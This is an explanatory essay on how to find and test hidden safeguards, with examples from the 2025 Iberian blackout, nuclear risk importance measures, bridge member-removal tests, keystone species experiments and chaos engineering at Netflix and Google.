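Engineers understand electricity grids far better than anyone understands most customs, so functional tracing should be easier for grids. Coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants generate power with heavy rotors that turn in step with the grid. People built these plants to supply energy, but their rotors also provide at least two kinds of protection.

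Spinning generators give the grid inertia and voltage support. When a power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall, and the momentum of the remaining rotors slows the fall, which gives other equipment time to respond. Generators support voltage through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. A generator can supply reactive power to raise the voltage or absorb it to lower the voltage, smoothly and automatically, by adjusting the current in its rotor.

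Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronic converters called inverters. Inverters do not automatically reproduce either effect, but engineers can program them to help with both.

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025) recounts that solar power had been providing 59 percent of Spain's electricity and that critics soon blamed a lack of inertia. Reuters, the *Telegraph* and the *New York Times* all raised that possibility, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Smarter Integration of Renewables Could Have Prevented the Blackout in Spain*. The hypothesis was reasonable, because inertia does help protect a grid and solar panels have no rotors to supply it.

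ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official European investigation, attributed the blackout to a combination of factors that let the voltage rise out of control. In its simulations, Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of sync with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, so inertia was the wrong function to single out. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that the "key phenomenon" was ineffective voltage control in Spain.

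Most of Spain's wind and solar plants had to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 units of ordinary power would absorb only 10 if its output fell to 50. That drop would push the voltage up, even if it was already too high.

Shortly before the collapse, operators had calmed two episodes of oscillation by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which also raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that at 12:32 some large renewable plants reduced their output, and the voltage climbed. Just before 12:33, a protective shutdown of a transformer near Granada cut off 355 megawatts of generation. The grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 more within the next two seconds. Each loss removed more absorption and raised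 the voltage further, causing more plants to shut down.

Several other protections were weaker than they seemed:

- Some conventional generators that were supposed to control the voltage met their targets less than 75 percent of the time, and paid no penalty for it.
- Operators had to switch on shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. They ran out of time.
- Spain allowed voltages so close to the level at which generators disconnect that there was little or no margin between them.

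The emergency plan then made matters worse. It automatically disconnected customers as the frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of power. But Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage again. The designers had prepared mainly for failures that inertia helps with.

Not everyone accepted that inertia was irrelevant. Malý (2025) reports in *Spanish blackout 2025* that a study by the engineer Luis Rouco Rodríguez put inertia about 35 percent below the recommended level. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said inertia was above that level, though it had an obvious interest in the answer. The panel's simulations matter more than this dispute because they address whether extra inertia would have saved the grid, rather than whether Spain had met a recommendation.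 They are also more recent than Rouco's study.

The location of the generators mattered as well as their number, so counting them would not have been enough. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies paid for, found that fewer large generators with voltage control were running on the day of the incident than on any other day that year. Voltage is a local problem, and Bialek notes that only ten conventional plants were providing this kind of control, few of them in the south, where much of the solar power was. The system as a whole could have enough inertia while the south lacked voltage support.

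UKERC reports that the Spanish operator had already identified the gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. Spain's secretary of state for energy later blamed years of delay on companies that might not have wanted the change (Vélez, 2026, *El Gobierno atribuye el retraso de la CNMC en la norma clave*). In a statement carried by Strategic Energy, industry associations said that renewable plants had not been legally allowed to help control the voltage. Spain changed the rule on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

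Portugal already required its renewable plants to help control voltage, and Bialek says that it had no voltage problems before Spain's collapse brought it down. Spain's renewable plants could therefore have provided the missing voltage control, but Spain had not required them to. Protection also doesn't have to be very expensive. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) reports a simulation study of Europe's move to zero emissions. The study found that spending €1.1 to €2.5 billion a year on grid stability and transmission, about 2 percent more than Europe now spends on its electricity system, could reduce the added risk of blackouts.

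### A list of hypotheses

Functional tracing produces hypotheses, and the Iberian case shows why nobody should treat them as findings. A useful hypothesis names a hazard, explains how the practice might protect against it, and predicts what people would see if the practice stopped. For the temples, one such hypothesis is that shared fallow periods starve pests, so pest counts should rise where neighbours plant at different times. The claim that the temples "keep the community in balance" isn't useful because almost any outcome would fit it.

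Lists of possible protective functions will contain invented ones. People can think of a plausible benefit for nearly anything, and those whose jobs depend on a practice have a reason to look for one. Weak checks will not remove all the invented functions. Suppose a review lists 40 possible functions, of which 2 are real, and a later check confirms 80 percent of the real functions but also 10 percent of the invented ones. On average, it will confirm 1.6 real functions and 3.8 invented ones, so fewer than one in three of the confirmed functions will be real.

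The lists will also miss some functions. One way to estimate how many is to have two people trace the same practice separately and compare their lists, much as ecologists estimate the fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then fishing again. If the reviewers find *a* and *b* real functions, and *m* of these appear on both lists, then:

- estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*

If two reviewers list 12 and 10 functions, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 are probably still missing.

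The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every function is equally easy to find. By-product safeguards often violate the second assumption, because everyone misses the same obscure effects. Two experts listing the effects of diclofenac in 1990 could have produced identical lists that included pain relief and side effects in cattle but not the effect on vultures. The formula would then have given an estimate of zero missed effects.

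## Removing the safeguard in a model

Engineers can test a suspected safeguard without touching it by building a model of the system, deleting the safeguard from the model and recalculating the risk. This works particularly well for standby safeguards, such as a dam's spillway, because an analyst can simulate at any time a flood that might not occur for a century.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a particular accident could happen. Bell Telephone Laboratories first used one in 1962 to analyse the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, according to *System Reliability Theory* (Rausand, 2005). Nuclear engineers took up the method, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

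A small example comes from Lunt, in *Fault Tree Analysis*: a system that detects fires and sprays water on them. An analyst would work through it like this:

1. **Name the accident.** Here it is that the system fails to respond to a fire.
2. **Ask what would directly cause it.** Either the detectors miss the fire or the water doesn't come. One of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate.
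3. **Repeat the question until only single components are left.** The water doesn't come if the pump fails to start or the nozzles are blocked, which is another OR gate. The detectors miss the fire only if the smoke detector and the heat detector both fail, which is an AND gate.
4. **List the minimal cut sets**, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. There are three: the pump alone, the nozzles alone, and the two detectors together.
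5. **Put in the probabilities.** The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each set and adds up the sets.

Suppose the pump fails 1 percent of the time, the nozzles 0.1 percent and each detector 5 percent. The two detectors fail together 0.25 percent of the time, so the system fails about 1.35 percent of the time. To find out what the smoke detector contributes, the analyst sets its probability of failure to 100 percent and recalculates. The system now fails about 6.1 percent of the time, or 4.5 times as often.

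### Improving a safeguard and losing it

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) distinguishes two measures of a component's importance. Risk reduction worth is how far the risk would fall if the component never failed, which helps engineers decide what to improve. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is how far the risk would rise if the component always failed, which helps them decide what to look after.

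Only risk achievement worth (RAW) detects a safeguard that almost never fails. Making such a safeguard more reliable would barely reduce risk, so its risk reduction worth is low no matter how much depends on it. In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, Vesely and Davis (1985) applied both measures to existing risk analyses of nuclear plants and found that the components that mattered for reducing risk were not necessarily the ones that mattered for controlling it.

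Analysts also use two other measures. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, write the total risk as *aX* + *b*, where *X* is the probability that the component fails, *aX* is the risk that involves its failure and *b* is all the other risk. Then:

- RAW = (*a* + *b*) / (*aX* + *b*)
- Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) = *aX* / (*aX* + *b*)
- Birnbaum importance = *a*

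Fussell-Vesely (FV) importance is the share of the current risk that involves the component's failure. Birnbaum importance, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the risk if the component is certain to fail minus the risk if it is certain to work.

Suppose a hazard occurs 0.1 times a year and causes harm only if barriers A and B both fail. Each fails with probability 0.01, independently of the other. A separate path involving neither barrier causes another 0.0001 harms a year.

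| Change | Harms a year | Compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00011 | 1 |
| A never fails | 0.0001 | 0.91 |
| A removed | 0.0011 | 10 |
| A and B both removed | 0.1001 | 910 |

A has an FV of only 9 percent, so someone looking for the main causes of harm would focus on the separate path, which accounts for the other 91 percent. But A and B each have a RAW of 10. If each harm costs $1 billion, making A perfect would save $10,000 a year, while removing it would cost $990,000 a year.

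The second figure is 99 times the first. In general the ratio is (1 − *X*)/*X*, so it grows as the safeguard gets more reliable. For a barrier that fails once in 10,000 demands, the ratio is 9,999. Ranking safeguards by how much harm their failures cause now will therefore put the most reliable ones near the bottom.

Birnbaum importance does not depend on how reliable the component itself is. For a quiet safeguard this is partly a strength, because the analyst can calculate how much the system depends on the safeguard before finding out whether it works. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, note that some may regard this independence as a weakness. To save effort, they also suggest starting with rough figures for every component, then collecting good data only for those with a high Birnbaum importance.

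The drawback is that a broken safeguard has the same Birnbaum importance as a working one. Removing a safeguard would increase harm by *a* × (1 − *X*). If the safeguard is certain to fail, *X* is 1 and removing it adds no harm, as with the empty fire extinguisher. A high Birnbaum importance combined with a high *X* is a reason to repair the safeguard.

### Where the ratios mislead

RAW is a ratio, so it depends on how much other risk there is. If the separate path in the two-barrier example caused 0.01 harms a year instead of 0.0001, A's RAW would drop from 10 to 1.1. A would look dispensable, although removing it would still add $990,000 a year in expected harm.

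A component's RAW can also rise when the component itself hasn't changed. Laitonen and Niemelä, who work for the Finnish nuclear regulator, describe a line consisting of a pump, a valve and a pipe, which fails if any of the three fails. The pipe is very reliable, so its FV is about 0.1 percent, while its RAW is about 99. They then add a second pump and valve alongside the originals, which cuts the line's probability of failure from about 1 percent to 0.002 percent. The pipe's RAW rises to about 47,000, even though the pipe is unchanged and losing it would still disable the line. Its Birnbaum importance is 1 in both cases. Partly for this reason, they recommend using Birnbaum importance together with the probability of failure.

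Analysts can easily avoid the problem by subtracting instead of dividing. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* allows analysts to define RAW as either a ratio or a difference. Someone deciding whether to keep a safeguard needs the difference, because they can compare it with the cost of keeping the safeguard.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, described several further limits in a February 2000 letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, including a problem with the thresholds that plants use to sort components. Some applications counted a component as highly significant if its FV was above 0.1, if its RAW was above 100, or if its FV was above 0.005 and its RAW above 2, while others used different numbers. The committee called the choice of measures "somewhat arbitrary" and said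 that nobody knew how the thresholds related to the risk of damage to the reactor core.

The pipe in the Finnish example, with an FV of 0.00098 and a RAW of 98.9, would miss all three of those criteria even though the line cannot work without it. It would miss the last criterion by about 1 percent.

Classifying a component as unimportant can also make it less reliable, because the plant may then maintain it to a lower standard. NRC staff raised this concern about one proposed set of criteria, which would have classified some components as low-significance in areas where flooding analyses gave a chance of core damage above 1 in 1,000. Plants could then have repaired those components with lower-quality materials with unknown failure probabilities.

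The committee also warned that analysts usually calculate these measures for one component at a time, but some decisions affect whole groups. Suppose an owner adds a third barrier, C, which has the same 1 percent probability of failure, to the original two-barrier example.

| Barriers removed | Harms a year | Compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001001 | 1 |
| Any one | 0.00011 | 1.1 |
| Any two | 0.0011 | 11 |
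| All three | 0.1001 | 1,000 |

Each barrier now has a RAW of only 1.1, because the other two mask its loss. Three managers who each saw that figure could each remove a different barrier, together multiplying the risk by 1,000. Rerunning the model after every removal would catch the mistake, because removing the first barrier raises the RAW of each remaining one to 10.

Testing every combination in advance is harder. A plant with 100 safeguards has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The fault tree narrows the search because its minimal cut sets list the combinations of failures that would cause the accident. The committee found that some plant operators did not use importance measures and instead looked for combinations of components that would be enough to prevent the accident. The committee thought this approach might be good at preserving several layers of protection.

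All these calculations get harder when components fail together. Rausand points out that Birnbaum's definition assumes independence and cannot be used when a common cause disables several components. Suppose that in the two-barrier example a power cut disables both A and B one time in a thousand, and that each still fails 1 percent of the time overall. The present risk nearly doubles, to about 0.00021 harms a year, and A's RAW falls from 10 to about 5. An analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the risk and overestimate A's value.

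The committee preferred to calculate a decision's effect on overall risk directly where possible. Otherwise, it wanted an expert panel to decide after seeing the limits of the measures and calculations of how far the ranking changes under other assumptions.

### Ronan Point and alternate load paths

Structural engineers have their own way of removing parts of a structure in a model, which owes much to a gas explosion in London. On 16 May 1968, Ivy Hodge set off the explosion when she struck a match in her kitchen on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats. *Progressive Collapse Basics* (Nair, 2004) describes how the explosion knocked out load-bearing concrete panels near the corner of the building. The floors above lost their support and fell, and their impact brought down the floors below, one after another, to the ground. Hodge survived, but four other people died.

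The builders had assembled the tower from precast panels without a frame, and the joints relied largely on friction. According to *Ronan Point Apartment Tower Collapse and Its Effect on Building*, the system was intended for buildings of only six storeys, and the tower had no alternate load paths, which are other routes for the weight to reach the ground if part of the structure fails. Building's *What went wrong and why* reports that the public inquiry concluded most engineers working on such blocks had never considered this kind of collapse. The inquiry recommended stronger steel connections and walls arranged so that other parts could take over the load. Many countries then added similar requirements to their building codes.

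Alternate load path analysis checks whether a structure has such routes:

1. The engineer models the structure and the loads on it.
2. They delete one member, such as a column.
3. They recalculate the forces in everything that remains.
4. If another member is now overloaded, they delete that one too and recalculate.
5. They continue until the structure either settles or collapses, then restore it and delete a different member.

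Removing a member from a model of a structure shows whether the structure would fail without it. It also shows which other members take up the load, including some that may have carried very little before.

### Cutting up a railway bridge

Engineers understand these hidden routes fairly well in buildings, but knew much less about them in steel truss bridges. For *Latent resistance mechanisms of steel truss bridges after critical failures*, Reyes-Suárez, Buitrago and colleagues (2025) therefore built a 6-metre model of one span of a Spanish railway bridge and cut through its members. The original span was 21 metres long, so the 6-metre model was at a scale of 1 to 3.5. The railway bridge had opened in 1915 and closed in 2023.

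The span has a truss on each side. Each truss has long horizontal bars, called chords, at the top and bottom, with vertical and diagonal bars between them. Bracing ties the two trusses together, and transverse beams help carry the track.

| Member cut | Tests | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom chord at mid-span | 1 | 80 kN |
| Vertical | 1 | 80 kN |
| Diagonal | 1 | 80 kN, then increased until collapse |
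| Horizontal bracing | 2 (one bar, then two) | 80 kN |
| Vertical bracing | 2 (one bar, then two) | 80 kN |
| Transverse beam | 2 (partly cut, then fully) | 14 kN |

The load of 80 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of eight tonnes, represented the bridge's own weight and the heaviest axles of two rail vehicles standing at mid-span, scaled down for the model. The researchers had multiplied it by 1.9 to allow for the jolt when a member fails suddenly. They measured the response with 80 strain gauges and 14 displacement sensors, and welded each cut member back together before the next test.

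The bridge withstood all nine cuts at these loads. The team then checked a computer model against the measurements and used it to simulate 222 removals, covering the main members throughout the span. Each time, the bridge redistributed the load through some combination of six mechanisms, such as twisting of the whole span or bending of the bars around the gap. These mechanisms differ substantially from those designers rely on for an undamaged bridge.

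In a companion paper, *Robustness of Ageing Steel Bridges*, Reyes-Suárez and colleagues report that cutting the bottom chord reduced strain in the neighbouring chords on the damaged side by as much as 80 percent and increased it on the undamaged side by more than 80 percent. Strain in the horizontal bracing changed by over 100 percent because the bracing was now carrying much of the load from one truss to the other.

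Cutting the bracing by itself had much less effect. An engineer who deleted one member at a time and looked only at the immediate result would rank the bracing low, even though it helps hold the bridge up once a chord has failed. The three barriers posed the same problem. To measure how much the bracing helps, the engineer has to delete it together with a chord, but the team's simulations each began with the loss of a single member.

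In ten simulated cases, the damaged bridge could also carry between 1.8 and 3.0 times the test load before collapsing. Losing a bottom chord reduced this capacity the most, while losing a top chord or a vertical made the final collapse more sudden. *Experimental Investigation of the Robustness of Scaled Steel Truss Bridge Specimens*, which reports a separate set of tests, found that the top chord was the most critical member because removing it changed the strain elsewhere the most. As with the nuclear measures, the ranking depends on what the engineers measure. López, Barros and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-based structural assessment of steel truss bridges subjected to failure scenarios*, combine eleven simulated member failures with estimates of extreme traffic loads, so that the ranking reflects what the bridge is likely to face over a century.

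These tests don't establish that old truss bridges can generally lose a member safely. The researchers welded every joint of their model at full strength, whereas the joints of a real bridge may have been rusting for a century. The tests also covered only vertical loads. The engineer Juan José López Cela, who considered the work rigorous, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *How to prevent a steel bridge from collapsing after an accident* (2025) that the tests left out braking, wind and earthquakes.

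The team's Pont3 Project page contrasts two real bridges. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007 after an initial failure spread, while the I-40 bridge in Memphis stayed standing with a major fracture that went unnoticed for a long time. The Memphis bridge kept a clean record during that time because its other members masked the loss.

### What the model leaves out

The main limit of this method is that engineers cannot delete a safeguard that their model leaves out. Engineers designing a truss usually treat its joints as hinges that turn freely, but real riveted joints are stiff. Buitrago, Bertolesi and Calderón, in *Robustness of steel truss bridges*, tested a full-scale truss and found that its ability to survive damage came from the joints' resistance to bending. If an engineer deleted a bar from a model with hinged joints, the calculation would already lack that protection.

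In that case the model would make the bridge look weaker than it is. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Jeff Kaufman's closet stud had ended up helping to support the second floor, but a model based on the original plans of the house would show it carrying no weight. Deleting it from the model would change nothing, so the builder would conclude that the real stud was safe to cut out.

Nuclear engineers have a formal version of this problem. Under draft guidance from NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, a system that is not in a plant's model of internal accidents becomes a candidate for the "low safety-significant" category for those accidents. Engineers must also check the system against fires, earthquakes and other hazards, consider whether it adds a layer of defence, and put the result to an expert panel. But the starting assumption is that systems left out of the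 model do not matter. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards listed human performance, fires, and periods of shutdown or low-power operation among the things that risk models often covered incompletely.

Models are especially likely to omit by-product safeguards. A model of Indian public health built in 1990 would probably have left out vultures. A flowchart of an office would show the clerk as a box that orders go into and come out of, so an analyst could replace the box with software and see identical results in the flowchart. The tracing described in the previous section therefore has to come first.

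Even rough numbers can be useful once somebody has thought of the clerk's refusal. Suppose an unlawful payment order arrives once a century and would cost $100 million, and that other safeguards would stop only half of such orders. Nobody knows how likely the clerk is to refuse, so the analyst tries probabilities from 10 to 90 percent. The clerk then prevents between $50,000 and $450,000 of expected loss a year. If replacing the clerk saves $40,000 a year, the office should keep the check or build an equivalent one into the software, because even the lowest estimate exceeds the saving. If replacing the clerk saves $200,000, the right choice depends on how likely the clerk is to refuse, and the analyst needs better evidence about that.

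Some of that evidence can come from removing real parts on a small scale. The bridge researchers could do this because they had built a bridge that nobody needed to cross. They made nine real cuts and compared the results with their model's predictions before relying on its 222 simulated cuts.

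## Removing the safeguard on purpose, on a small scale

Removing one piece of a real shoreline or computer network can reveal protection that no analyst had listed. A model can't reveal that protection, because it shows only the effects of parts that somebody has put into it.

In June 1963 the ecologist Robert Paine began clearing starfish from a stretch of rock about eight metres long and two metres high at Mukkaw Bay, on the Pacific coast of Washington State. He prised the starfish off with a crowbar, kept the rock clear, and left the stretch next to it alone for comparison.

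Paine (1966), in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, reported that the untouched stretch looked the same as before. On the rock cleared of starfish, barnacles had taken 60 to 80 percent of the space by September. By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding them out. Most of the seaweeds had disappeared or were disappearing, and the chitons and larger limpets had left for lack of food and space. The number of species fell from 15 to 8.

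Starfish of this kind don't eat sponges or anemones, but the sponges disappeared as well and the anemones thinned out. The starfish had been protecting them by eating the mussels and barnacles that would otherwise have covered the rock. A reviewer who had listed everything the starfish ate would have missed this protection.

In 1969 Paine introduced the term "keystone" for such animals. According to Scientific American's *The Man Whose Dynasty Changed Ecology*, the term refers to the central stone that keeps an arch from crumbling, and a keystone species has influence that far exceeds its abundance.

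But the result depends on which species one counts. Paine's figures cover only those that live on the rock itself. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine’s 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, point out that mussel beds shelter hundreds of others. At Tatoosh Island, also in Washington, they put the total at about 45 species where starfish are present and more than 300 where mussels have taken over. Keeping the starfish therefore protects the seaweeds but may not maximize the total number of species.

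### The design of a removal trial

Experimenters in very different fields use much the same design:

1. **Choose a bounded part of the system.** If the trial goes badly, the damage should stay within it. Paine used 16 square metres of a long coast.
2. **Remove one thing.** If several things change at once, as they did when Bali's rice farmers switched crops, chemicals and calendar together, nobody can tell which of them mattered.
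3. **Keep a control.** A storm or a warm summer would have affected both of Paine's stretches, so he could put the difference between them down to the starfish with more confidence.
4. **Watch for long enough.** If Paine had stopped in September, he would have concluded that starfish hold back barnacles, and missed the mussels.
5. **Be able to restore what was removed.** Paine could simply stop pulling starfish off the rock.

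It also helps to decide beforehand what will count as harm, given how much the choice of species mattered at Mukkaw Bay. One pair of plots is weak evidence. Paine told Lafferty and Suchanek that his paper had been "a rush job characteristic of an eager assistant professor", and that he began to think the finding was general only after getting a similar result in New Zealand.

How long the trial needs to run depends on how often the safeguard is needed. Suppose the organisation suspends the $20,000 inspection, which might be preventing $2 million of harm a year, at 5 percent of its sites for one year. If the inspection prevents 200 incidents a year costing $10,000 each, the trial should produce about 10 extra incidents, which somebody will probably notice. If it prevents one $200 million disaster a century, the trial has a 0.05 percent chance of causing that disaster, and otherwise nobody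 will see any effect. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but a trial of this size can detect only small, frequent harm.

Starfish feed all the time, so Paine had results within months. A standby safeguard acts only when it is needed, so the experimenter usually has to create that need as well as remove the safeguard.

### A fish that ate seaweed only in an emergency

Plant-eating fish, particularly parrotfish and surgeonfish, help keep seaweed from taking over coral reefs. When people catch too many of them, seaweed can replace the coral. *Sleeping functional group drives coral-reef recovery* (Bellwood, Hughes and Hoey, 2006) tested whether the same fish could bring back a reef that seaweed had already overrun.

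The researchers built mesh cages over two 25-square-metre plots on the Great Barrier Reef, keeping out all fish longer than 10 centimetres. After three years, seaweed cover had increased more than fiftyfold. They then removed the mesh, filmed the plots from dawn to dusk for five days, and counted the bites each species took.

Only two of the 43 local species of plant-eating fish fed on the seaweed, and they seemed to take only small amounts from its surface. A batfish, *Platax pinnatus*, which biologists had considered an invertebrate eater, did most of the clearing. It tore off and swallowed large chunks. Much of the seaweed was gone after ten days, and within eight weeks the plots had no more of it than the control sites.

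The researchers called the batfish a "sleeping functional group", meaning one that takes on a role only in exceptional circumstances. Observing a healthy reef would not have revealed this standby safeguard, because a diver who recorded what every fish ate would have classed the batfish as an invertebrate feeder. Even a removal trial like Paine's would probably have missed it, because keeping batfish away from a reef with no tall seaweed removes nothing that the reef is using at the time. The team found the batfish's role by first letting the reef degrade.

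The experiment also shows that counting safeguards can be misleading. With 43 plant-eating species, the reef seemed to have plenty of backups, but nearly all could only help prevent the takeover, not reverse it. Batfish are comparatively rare and had no legal protection. The plots were small patches of a much larger reef, so it is unclear whether a few batfish could clear seaweed that had spread for kilometres.

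### Puncturing the tyre on purpose

In a post about its computer systems, Netflix (2011) suggested testing a spare tyre before it is needed by poking a hole in a good tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon and practising changing it. That would be expensive with real tyres, but deliberately causing failures in rented computers costs almost nothing. Engineers call this fault injection.

Netflix's best-known tool for this is Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random while they are serving customers. It runs during working hours, with engineers standing by, so that the company finds weaknesses then rather than in the middle of the night. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that all Netflix engineers came to routinely design their services to survive the loss of a server.

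Later experiments added a control group. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, use the example of the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, although they may have to find their place again. The test works like this:

1. The platform picks 1 percent of current users at random as the treatment group and another 1 percent as the control group.
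2. It sends each group to its own small set of servers.
3. For the treatment group only, every request to the bookmark service fails.
4. The platform compares how many people in each group manage to start a video.
5. It stops early if too many customers are having trouble, and otherwise restores normal service at the end.

The experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five, and together may affect no more than 5 percent of the traffic in any region. They showed that some services mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. The owners would have called these services optional because the software had a fallback for when they failed, but the fallback wasn't good enough. Before running any experiments, the team also found some badly matched settings just by collecting information about every service in one place.

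A staged failure tests a system only against the kind of failure that somebody thought to imitate. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system coped. Netflix still had an incident that its testing tool could not imitate, in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them.

Fault injection also doesn't measure how often emergencies happen. The owner of the building with the non-return valve could lower the water pressure on purpose and see whether dirty water flows back into a test tank. That would show whether the valve works (*s*), but not how often the pressure drops by itself (*d*).

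### A service that was too reliable

Google has used deliberate failures for a different purpose. Chubby is an internal service that helps programs on many machines agree on basic facts, such as which machine is in charge. It usually runs as five copies, and at least three have to be working.

Burrows (2006) complained that developers tended to treat Chubby "as though it were always available". When the copy of Chubby in charge fails, the others normally elect a replacement within seconds. One team's system responded to each election by starting recovery procedures on hundreds of machines, which took tens of minutes. Burrows estimated that this multiplied both the duration of a single failure and the number of machines affected by a hundred.

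At first, Google's engineers reviewed how each team planned to use Chubby, supplied software that shielded programs from its outages, and investigated each outage to make other systems less sensitive to the next. But real outages of the worldwide version of Chubby were so rare that teams kept adding programs that could not work without it.

The engineers therefore began to cause outages themselves. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users build on the reliability they actually get, whatever the provider has promised. If real failures have not used up Chubby's permitted downtime in a quarter, the engineers take the service down on purpose. A service that promises 99.99 percent availability, for example, may be down for about 53 minutes a year (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017, *The Calculus of Service Availability*).

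Chubby's clean record had made it more load-bearing, since each quiet year encouraged more teams to depend on it. A single test would have found only the dependencies that existed that day, whereas regular outages expose new ones soon after teams add them, when they are still easy to remove.

### Effects that a small trial misses

Small trials can miss effects that appear only at full scale. Netflix was already using Chaos Monkey to shut down single servers when a whole zone of the Amazon data centres it rents failed in 2012. According to the company's account in SiliconANGLE (2012), a flaw in the software that distributes traffic sent many requests to the failed zone.

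One obvious response is to make the trials bigger in steps. By 2017 Netflix was rehearsing every month for the loss of an entire Amazon region, which is made up of several zones. It couldn't switch off a region, so it redirected that region's customers to the others and watched what happened. This tests whether the remaining regions can carry the load, but it could easily miss a flaw that appears only when programs try to contact machines that have stopped responding.

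Going step by step helps only if every step exercises the part in question. In 2025 Google gradually released new code in the system that checks permissions and quotas for its cloud services. The code contained a fault that only a certain kind of policy change could trigger (Congdon, 2025, *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*). No such change occurred during the release, so every stage looked fine. When one finally came, it applied worldwide and crashed the system everywhere at once. Google could have caught the fault by making that kind of change on purpose at an early stage, or by releasing policy changes gradually too.

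A small trial can miss a safeguard's effect when the places that keep the safeguard also protect the place that removes it. If most houses on a street have burglar alarms, burglars may avoid the street, and a household that switches its alarm off for a year will probably notice no difference. It would be better to switch off the alarms on whole streets and compare them with streets that keep theirs on.

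Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. If 0.1 percent of viewers use a particular brand of television, and a fault stops all of them from watching, total video starts fall by only 0.1 percent. Netflix could put more of these viewers into its experiments, but has been reluctant because any harm would then affect more of them.

Delay is harder to deal with. Paine noted that his shore was still changing when he published, and a village that shortened its cassava soaking for a month might see no illness. Experimenters can instead look for an early sign, such as the share of rock covered by mussels or the amount of cyanide left in the flour. But they already need a good idea of how the safeguard works to choose the right sign, so functional tracing is useful here too.

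### Backups and adaptation

Removing one safeguard at a time will make a masked one seem to do nothing. *The emergent role of small-bodied herbivores* (Kuempel and Altieri, 2017) describes a case in Panama. Disease had nearly wiped out the main grazing urchin, people had overfished the large parrotfish, and on some reefs more than 90 percent of the coral had recently died. Yet seaweed covered less than 3 percent of the seabed on average, when it should have taken over.

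The researchers put seaweed in two kinds of cage. Fine mesh kept out all the grazers, while coarse mesh kept out only the large ones. Small urchins and parrotfish ate more than 90 percent of the seaweed in the coarse cages, but significantly more survived in the fine cages. An experimenter who used only the coarse cages might have concluded that these reefs did not need grazers.

Experimenters therefore need to remove safeguards in pairs or groups as well as singly. For two safeguards, this takes four plots: one with both, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. Nobody can test every combination, so it makes sense to start with backups that might fail together. For example, Treynor and colleagues point out that a single network failure can cut off copies of data in different places at once.

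Other parts of the system may also adapt during the trial. After Paine removed the starfish, a small predatory snail became 10 to 20 times as common. It probably slowed the mussels down, but it did not save the other species. The snail ate barnacles one at a time, whereas a starfish could eat 20 to 60 at once.

In Panama the adaptation seems to have worked, but slowly. Studies done 10 to 15 years after the urchin disease found that other urchins had not made up for the loss. Kuempel and Altieri suggest that small grazers took about 30 years to do so, though they are unsure of the timing. So a removal that looks disastrous after ten years could look harmless after thirty.

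People adapt faster, in ways that can spoil a short trial. If a hospital drops its second check on prescriptions for a month, nurses who know about the trial may check more carefully themselves, which they could not keep up for years. The hospital can allow for this by recording how much extra time they spend. Adversaries may take longer to respond. A warehouse that sends its watchman away for a week will probably have no thefts, because no thief will have found out yet. The only solution is a longer trial, which also gives thieves more time to steal.

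### Harms too grave to risk

Some safeguards are too important to remove even briefly. For example, it would be wrong to switch off a random 1 percent of pacemakers to see which patients need them. Treynor and colleagues argue that most online services should settle for slightly less than perfect reliability, but they make an exception for antilock brakes and pacemakers.

Netflix faces a milder version of this problem. Its platform does not automatically run an experiment if the software has no fallback for the failure, or if engineers have recorded that the failure stops people from watching or signing up. So the parts that matter most get the fewest tests. The list of excluded experiments is still useful, because any part engineers are afraid to switch off for 1 percent of users is a good candidate for a load-bearing one. They can test it on a copy, as the Spanish bridge researchers did,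 or in a simulation.

It can also be hard to know in advance whether a trial is reversible, because putting a safeguard back does not always restore the earlier state. Sura, Lloyd-Smith and Fong (2025), in *Herbivore community function shapes resilience and bistability of coral reefs*, built a mathematical model that separates grazers, which crop short algae, from browsers, which eat tall seaweed. Under the same fishing pressure, a simulated reef could end up with more than 60 percent coral or less than 20 percent, depending only on how much it had at the start. When grazers dominated, a reef that had lost its coral could stay that way even after all fishing stopped.

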